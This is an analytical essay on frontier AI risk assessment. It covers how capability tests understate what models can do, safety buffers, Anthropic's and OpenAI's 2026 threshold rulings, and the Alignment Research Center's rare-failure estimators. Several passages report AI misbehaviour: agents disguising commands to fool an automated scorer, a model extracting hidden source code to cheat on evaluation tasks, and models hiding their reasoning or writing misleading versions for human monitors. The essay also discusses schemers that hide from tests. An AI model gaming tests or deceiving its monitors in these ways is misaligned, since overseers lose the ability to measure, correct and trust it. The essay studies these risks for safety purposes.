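Some researchers doubt that an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after one more training run. They expect a long series of models, each slightly more capable and independent than the last. A tendency to act covertly would grow along the series and cause small failures, then larger ones, well before a model could cause a catastrophe. On this view, developers would learn which methods were failing while the failures were still survivable, though these researchers do not claim that developers will fix the problems in time.

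Their critics accept that ability grows smoothly, but argue that at some point a model that tried to take control from its developers would succeed, and that no test can reproduce this change in advance. Suppose scheming models can hide reliably once they pass some level of ability X, and could take control at a much higher level Y. Developers can then study schemers only below X but need methods that work up to Y. Just below X, where the evidence would be most useful, schemers are already hard to catch, and a method that seems to stop a model from scheming may only have taught it to hide better.

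The Hugging Face incident supports parts of both arguments. The harm was limited and came after two months of smaller incidents, much as the gradual view predicts. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, expects the scale to grow quickly. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, which he offers in support of slowing the whole industry, including his competitors.

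There is also some evidence for the critics' point about hiding. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands the agents had disguised. These were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automated scorer, but the investigators could not rule out having missed subtler ones. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had been trying to, and doubts that the next warning will be as clear. If she is right, a developer that waits for larger failures before switching to worst-case assurance may stop seeing failures around when it most needs to act.

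## The gap between tested and reachable capability

The alarm formula includes a factor g because tests tend to underestimate a model's ability. The worked example used g = 4 for convenience. The true size of g depends on the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the ability a test shows and the ability someone could elicit from the model. If the gap is wide, a developer can keep citing an inability argument, backed by tests run honestly, after the argument has stopped being true.

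### Why a test sets only a lower bound

Suppose the example company wants to know whether its coding agent can write a back door that an expert would miss. Its testers try several ways of running the agent, each one a combination of prompt, tools, supporting software, extra training and computing time. If s(e) is the agent's success rate when they run it in way e, the testers learn

max s(e), for e among the ways they tried,

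but the agent's reachable ability is

max s(e), for e among all the ways anyone could use.

An agent's reachable ability is at least as high as the testers' best result, and can be much higher, because they try only a few of the possible ways of running it. If the agent writes one successful back door, the testers know that it can, but if it never does, they know only that the ways they tried didn't work.

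Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more thorough testing cannot remove this asymmetry, because testers have no principled method for telling whether they have found the best way to run a model. People also keep inventing new ways to run models after testing ends.

Failing to find an ability is still some evidence that attackers can't reach it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model, provided they are better than any attacker at drawing harmful abilities out of it. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. Their results put an upper bound on what a certain class of attacker can do, but the bound lasts only until someone steals the model's parameters. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation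 for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a model's performance varies with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise, so a novice and a state laboratory can get different things out of the same model.

If the danger is the model itself, testers have no outside attacker whose efforts they can try to beat. A misaligned model acting on its own may use abilities that testers failed to elicit. It may also recognise a test or hold back during one. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

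### Prompts, tools and supporting software

GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, is an early and extreme example of this gap. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Another team then ran it with new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Barnett and Thiergart report that, with this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

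Recent models show large gaps too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions, and models are scored on how few moves they need compared with human players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3% and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

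OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than the leaderboard suggested, but ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model came out, gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets any company's model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations.

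| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Adapter score divided by Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 1.6 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 2.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 5.6 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 2.7 |

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model faces the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, set a Provider Adapter score beside a Standard one. But the higher score is the relevant one for assessing danger, since someone who wants to do harm will use whatever setup works best. Here the better setup was also cheaper, at $17,332 against $26,098 for the runs at maximum effort.

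The gap in the table also varies too much for a company to measure it once and apply the same correction afterwards. The adapter multiplied Astra's score by 5.6 at low effort and by 1.6 at maximum effort, and OpenAI's two settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9.

The gap may narrow as models need less help. Barnett and Thiergart thought this possible for models trained to act on their own, though they called the prediction very uncertain. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where the model could execute its own code, and Astra built board parsers, search algorithms and planners for each game. A model that writes its own scaffolding depends less on the skill of its testers. A test without a code environment would not reveal the tools such a model can build.

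### Training after the test and computing at run time

A developer or an attacker can also train a finished model further, often for very little money. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques for improving a model after its main training run. It measures each technique's gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique.

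| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Training to use a search engine, calculator and other tools | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
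| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on well-cleaned technical text | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | about 10% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to publish results from tests on which their technique does well. A huge gain can also mean only that more training does little for that kind of test. Some of their estimates for combined techniques are equivalent to increasing training compute by thousands of times or more, and they don't trust those estimates. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so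 outsiders can no longer get those particular gains by adding them.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it measured how much more capability an outsider could draw out of the model. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical experts and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

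The altered model scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on OpenAI's internal tests overall, and o3 was below High, the company's label for abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. The altered model did about as well as o3 on outside biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group also concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. These results set an upper bound of the limited kind that Barnett and Thiergart allow, for one budget and the methods of mid-2025.

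More computing at run time helps some abilities much more than others. When Wallace and colleagues had copies of the model answer biology questions independently and took the most common answer, performance did not improve. In an older coding experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a small model given a million attempts per problem beat a model that was trained with about 100 times as much computing and given a thousand attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that testers can run a program to see whether it works, while a vote only returns the model's most common answer. An attacker can also usually tell whether a hacking attempt worked, so a test with a tight computing budget may understate hacking ability more than biological knowledge.

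### How to score a model that cheats

The size of the gap sometimes depends on what the tester counts as a success. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model that METR had run with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
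|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding them leaves METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide. Counting them as successes mixes the ability to do the work with the ability to defeat the test. The rule that a success proves an ability therefore holds only if the model succeeded by doing the task, though a developer worried about hacking might want to count cheating as a separate ability.

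Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* places the 11.3-hour figure about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so a reader who saw only that number would have concluded that Sol was no advance. If 71 hours is closer to the truth, the usual rule produced a sixfold underestimate, worse than the fourfold error in the illustration. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It looked instead at the long-term trend and at other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

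METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats. So two testers using the same model, tasks and scoring rule could get different horizons if they worded their prompts differently.

### How companies set safety buffers

A safety buffer is the margin between a warning level and the higher level of capability that a company believes to be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend one because every measured ability is a lower bound on what the model can do. They suggest creating it by lowering either the success rate at which a task counts as passed or the number of tasks that a model must pass. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a rule of this kind, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the warning level as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks.

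The curves used to estimate time horizons give a rough idea of how much warning a 10% pass mark provides. Suppose success falls along a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Its 10% horizon is then 5^(ln 9/ln 4), or about 13, times its 50% horizon. If the danger begins when models succeed at a task half the time, they reach the 10% mark about 3.7 doublings of the time horizon earlier, which is about 15 months at one doubling every four months.

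A fourfold understatement uses up eight of those months, leaving seven. That is less than the delays in the illustration, which came to 10 months even with a research programme of only six months. Testing against a pass mark this low also takes many attempts per task, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels, at which it expects a model to pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Its early-warning tests have an alert threshold meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The company can test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*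 (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April, added Tracked Capability Levels for some areas. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls these an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

According to Barnett and Thiergart, OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depend on a buffer between warning signs and danger but do not discuss it explicitly.

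Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On whether a framework explains how later improvements to a model affect the assessment of its abilities, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Google DeepMind got 25% for its buffer, and seven companies got 10% or less. Microsoft commits to retesting models at least every six months to account for better training and tools. If a model's horizon doubled every four months, it would grow almost threefold in six months.

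Scores for the effort companies promise to put into drawing out their models' abilities were more uneven. OpenAI received 90% and Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, while five companies received 0%. Only Anthropic tied how often it tests to both fixed periods and growth in computing. The scores are based on what the documents promise, so a company may do better or worse in practice. They also predate version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework.

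### What a buffer cannot cover

A buffer works if a model shows a recognisable weaker ability, a precursor, well before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart think companies have little evidence that models will do this. If the gap between the two abilities is shorter than expected, a model can cross it between two tests. One change in training may also produce both abilities together. A better way of running models can raise both at once, in a model the company has already tested and deployed.

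GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of flaws, which is under a 10% pass mark, and new scaffolding raised that to 71% without further training. Anthropic's rule applied the mark to each task separately, so the comparison is loose, but modestly lowering a pass mark would not cover an increase of that size.

A company that sets its buffer to match the largest past gap may still set it too small. A measured gap, like a measured ability, depends on the best method found so far. It is the difference between that method's results and those of ordinary testing, and someone may find a better method. But a very large buffer would set off alarms for models that are almost certainly harmless. A buffer as wide as the spread in Sol's results, for example, would set off the alarm about 18 months earlier.

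Developers may be able to use a smaller buffer if they watch how people use a model after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a company could examine customers' requests and block improvements that look risky. CSIS wants government agencies that buy advanced models to require a new assessment after any material change in performance. Both measures work best when the model runs on the developer's own servers, and neither covers a copy that someone has downloaded or stolen.

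Buffers also apply only to abilities that somebody thought to test. Stelling and colleagues found that no company commits to a process for discovering kinds of risk it has not already listed, and none scored above 10% on this point. Further training is the strongest tool testers have for drawing out abilities, but Barnett and Thiergart note that it needs examples, and people cannot supply examples of an attack nobody has thought of.

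## From warning sign to declared threshold

A safety buffer helps only if people act on the warning. At the example company, testers must produce a usable result, and safety staff must compare it with the written definition of the threshold. Then an executive or committee must decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and engineers must put the safeguards into force. The illustration allowed one month for the decision. OpenAI recently took 25 days to make one such decision, and Anthropic may have taken nearly four months to make another.

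### Where a warning can stall

The process can stall at each step. The tests may have run out of hard tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, reports that this had happened to Anthropic's best tests of research ability by August 2026. The threshold's definition may also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so the two reports did not apply quite the same standard. Finally, the people who must rule on whether the threshold has been crossed may ask for more evidence, which is easy to justify when the tests are ambiguous and a ruling would be expensive.

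Even after a ruling, the safeguards may not work. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. According to rud.is, the company then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

### Two burdens of proof

When the evidence is ambiguous, whether a company tightens its safeguards depends on where it puts the burden of proof. It can tighten them only once someone shows that a model is past the threshold, or tighten them unless someone rules that out. The two rules lead to the same decision for very weak and very strong models, but different decisions for those in between.

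METR's November estimate for Anthropic shows how wide that middle range can be. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so METR has neither shown a doubling nor ruled one out. If the interval kept the same proportions, the estimate would have to fall below about 1.4 to rule out a doubling or rise above about 2.5 to show one.

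The better rule depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model is past the threshold, S the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and L the cost of lacking safeguards that were needed. Acting is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)S, which means

p > S/(S + L)

If lacking necessary safeguards is 20 times as bad as having unnecessary ones, the company should act once the probability that safeguards are needed passes about 5%. A company that waits until it is 95% sure is acting as if unnecessary safeguards were 19 times as bad as missing ones.

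But a company required to rule out danger will struggle to clear any very capable model, because tests set only a lower bound on ability. Once its tests saturate, it cannot use them to clear any model, and the rule no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. The company then needs another kind of evidence, or it will be tempted to redefine the threshold.

### Opus 4 and Astra

Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 at its release in May 2025 without proof that the model was dangerous enough to require them. Its policy at the time set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), tiers of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. One threshold concerned help for people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed this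 threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied ASL-3 as a precaution, with stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters and filters aimed at requests for help with such weapons.

OpenAI also began by saying it could not rule out danger. On August 7, 2026, it announced that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have reached Critical, the highest level for hacking ability in its safety framework. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on September 1. Axios reported that day that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3.

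Two days is too short to build new safeguards, so OpenAI must have prepared them before the ruling. Anthropic had also been developing its filters before Opus 4 came out. Both companies could act on their doubts quickly because their safeguards were ready, and neither ruling prevented the release.

These safeguards mainly protected against people who might misuse or steal a model. Nobody has a comparable set ready for a model that may be working against its developer. A company that reached a decision about that danger just as quickly would still have to wait for research to produce such safeguards.

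### Anthropic's rulings on AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more closely related to worst-case assurance, because faster research leaves less time to learn how to supervise the next model. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a model could reach it under the company's policy. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is close to this.

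The alternative is that models improve at twice the baseline pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up even more. Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes such a doubling or expects one.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic assessed the risk from automated research in February 2026 using internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR concluded that the published report did not adequately support Anthropic's judgement. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

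As the tests saturated, Anthropic relied more on indirect evidence of how fast its models and research were improving. Its official position changed several times over the next three months.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position on the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report | Not reached, with less confidence than before |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | No sustained twofold acceleration driven by AI |
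| November 2 | Amended share prospectus | Might reach the threshold "imminently" |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not reach it, but the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Prospectus, amended again | Reached, given what the company expects of future models |

In the public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. Anthropic had therefore not ruled out a doubling in August, and a policy that required it to rule one out would have triggered then.

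METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes crossing a threshold from posing a high catastrophic risk. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

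If they had, 118 days passed before the November 10 ruling, almost one doubling of the time horizon at the rate in the illustration. If the example company took four months to decide instead of one, its 24-month alarm would drop from a time horizon of 20 minutes to one of about 12.

### What the two findings measure

Anthropic's September finding and METR's November finding both concern the pace at which models improve. The findings seem to conflict, but Anthropic and METR included different models, compared the pace with different baselines, and attributed different shares of the change to AI.

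thezvi gives the September estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5. That is compatible with METR's 1.9, since the September estimate was a minimum and METR also counted newer, unreleased models.

The word "driven" also matters, because Anthropic's policy asks only that automation account for a substantial part of a doubling. The number to compare with the threshold is therefore the total pace, including the part not due to AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling.

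METR's baseline is Anthropic's average pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The policy also requires a comparison with the company's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If that progress had been, hypothetically, 25% faster than METR's average, the 1.9 would become about 1.5. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

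*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Real research could be speeding up less than benchmark results suggest.

Researchers' productivity is a different quantity, and estimates of it are much higher. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these informal polls very little weight. Kwa (2026) is a METR researcher's personal view, which some colleagues reject. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than double each researcher's productivity,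 assuming the code is as good as before. Even so, a company whose researchers work twice as fast won't necessarily improve its models twice as fast, because experiments still need computing power and time.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the question. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help competitors speed up. That is a real drawback of disclosure, but Anthropic controls the evidence for a ruling it would have to act on.

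### A ruling based on forecasts

Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them. By the time they show a faster trend, that research is over and the resulting models may already be helping to build their successors. In October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred.

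The November 10 ruling partly avoids the delay by relying on forecasts. It came a day after the release of Mythos 5.2 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The system card and the prospectus are consistent, since the system card covers a single model and the prospectus covers the company's overall rate of progress. But Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A forecast can give a company earlier warning than a benchmark trend, but outsiders have less to check it against.

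Under its policy, once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to look for threats from insiders, including its own AI systems. It also plans systematic alignment assessments with interpretability tools and adversarial tests. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone. When Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications".

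Twenty days later Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. At one doubling every four months, 14 days is about a ninth of a doubling, while 60 to 90 days is between half and three quarters. Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. These measures give Anthropic more time, but none shows that the next model will be trustworthy.

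### Danger before release

The waiting period applies to models that Anthropic may never sell. AI speeds up a developer's research when the developer's own staff and agents use it, so a developer can cross a research threshold without releasing anything. Anthropic's staff were already using an unreleased model when they reported the twelvefold gain, so a check made only at release would have come too late.

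Internal use can also give a misaligned model better opportunities, because it may have access to the developer's code, computers and training process, where it could weaken the checks on itself or its successor. In its risk report, Anthropic judged that misalignment it knew about, or that appeared only in certain situations, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through outside use, compared with internal use. The report also describes a review before internal deployment. The Hugging Face attack shows why such a review might need to start even earlier, since most of the agents ran on an internal research model during a test.

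Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for Axios, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at both companies, who said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. If that is accurate, developers are losing one of their main ways of telling a well-behaved model from one that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

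The account is hard to check. Axios does not name the sources, state how many work at each company or publish any of the tests. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources cannot show what thousands of employees think. The sources also disagree, as some think the problem is fixable and others want the companies to stop training new models. Their account still deserves some weight because the companies have publicly acknowledged related problems. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

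Neither company denied, in the replies Axios reports, that staff have these doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also rejected one option under debate, keeping the strongest models for internal use only, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That option would prevent customers from misusing the models, but the models would still work on the company's own research, where an alignment failure could carry over into the next model.

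## How long worst-case methods take to develop

Safeguards against a model that may be working against its developer still require research, and R in the alarm formula is the time that research takes. The illustration set R at 24 months in one case and six in another. Nobody knows the real value, but researchers have worked on the main candidate methods for years, and their progress gives some idea of the pace.

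| Method | What goes in | What would come out | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic explanations | The model's parameters, a record of its training, a description of its inputs | An estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, even if nobody has seen it do so | Estimates for random networks, and rougher ones for single words from tiny language models | A way to find and describe what a trained network has learned |
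| Debate | Two copies of a model, human judges, further training during use | A cap on the share of dishonest answers | Better judgments when the debaters know more than the judge | Evidence that the model isn't holding back in training |
| Reading aims from internals | The model's internal activity, with examples of honest and dishonest behaviour | A detector for hidden aims | Partial findings, most reliable on simple models | A realistic schemer to test the detector on |

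### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on mechanistic explanations. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, mentions its reputation for unusually abstract work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes the plan. ARC would watch a model's training and record the structure that forms in it. It would use that structure to estimate how often the finished model would cause a catastrophe, without the developer needing to catch the model misbehaving, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

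Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example of how knowing a network's structure helps. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If someone can tell from the network's internals that the conditions are independent, they can calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that chance by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. The company in the earlier example multiplied its two automated reviewers' error rates without knowing that the errors were independent, which is the kind of knowledge ARC wants to supply.

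Its guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Suppose we want the average output of a network M over its inputs x. Running M on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging gives an expected squared error of ε² × Var(M). ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator G that does at least as well in about the same time, given the parameters θ and a short explanation π of the network's structure:

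average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var(M(c, x))

Here c is a randomly chosen question about the network. Without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

G must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not defined formally. ARC's working rule, which is the right one for dealing with a schemer, is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it returns 1 on each of the 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator with no other information would give 100/2^n, because it adjusts the rough estimate only for the inputs that were checked.

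An estimator that only matched sampling would not be enough for safety, though. An event with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the typical error after 1/ε² samples is ε√p, which is smaller than p only with more than 1/p samples. The example company could tolerate about 3 back doors in 10 billion changes. To estimate a rate that low usefully, an estimator that only matched sampling would need as much computing as 3 billion runs. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure. The safety benefit depends on that expectation, which has not yet been tested on any trained network of realistic size.

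### Experiments on rare outputs

The first experiments were on language models with one, two and four layers. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a given token, a word or piece of a word, would be a model's top choice on random inputs of some kind, such as strings of Python code. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to learn the true rates, and picked 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then had to estimate those rates from 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

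One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token, samples them more often and corrects for the oversampling. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal values and uses its tail to estimate the probability of the rare event. The best method of this kind splits each recorded value into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them in every pairing, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

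Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better. This is disappointing for worst-case assurance because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the failure, and a scheming model may fail only on inputs that nobody can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can find an input that yields a chosen output, but the chance of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Extrapolation could work in such a case. Developers could also train a model to lower an extrapolated estimate, whereas training against importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them.

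The lowest rate in the experiment, one in a billion, is close to the 3 in 10 billion that the example company needs. But outputting a single token is much simpler than inserting a back door, which takes a series of deliberate actions. The inputs were also artificial, with each token drawn independently of the others.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found the earlier methods fragile. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted for these zeros using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu built an estimator that approaches the rare event through a series of easier thresholds and multiplies the chances of passing each one. It usually beat extrapolation when over- and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates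 counted much more, as they would in a catastrophe audit, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The largest model tested still had four layers.

ARC's strongest result is for simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, or stacks of fully connected layers, with random weights and bell-curve inputs. The method describes the distribution of values at each layer by its mean, its covariances and higher-order terms called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It computes each layer's description from the previous one, without running any inputs through the network. The paper proves that, for a network of width n and a small enough error ε, the method takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε².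 In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, it beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

The theorem about random networks is evidence for ARC's approach, because it shows that analysing a network's parameters can beat sampling. But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no aims to hide. The proof also holds only for a fixed number of layers, and the method handles depth worse than sampling does. ARC first described the technique in an appendix to a 2022 paper, so it took about four years to get from the idea to a theorem about untrained networks.

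### ARC's remaining steps

ARC lists five ingredients, one of them optional. They are at very different stages.

| Ingredient | State | Would more people speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of network | Done for wide random perceptrons, open for recurrent networks and transformers | Yes, separate groups can each take one kind |
| Finding structure in a trained network and turning it into an explanation | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands | Little, until there is one |
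| Real-world inputs | A set of bounded technical questions, barely begun | Later, once ARC can split off pieces |
| A precise definition of the behaviour to reward | The most neglected part, and untestable for years | Few people know enough of both ARC's methods and alignment |
| Detecting good results reached for the wrong reasons (optional) | Nobody has a well-defined conjecture | Not yet |

Finding structure is the hard part. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) say they have many half-formed ideas about it, and *Mike's-Eye View* says continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag. By the end of 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer but had not solved them.

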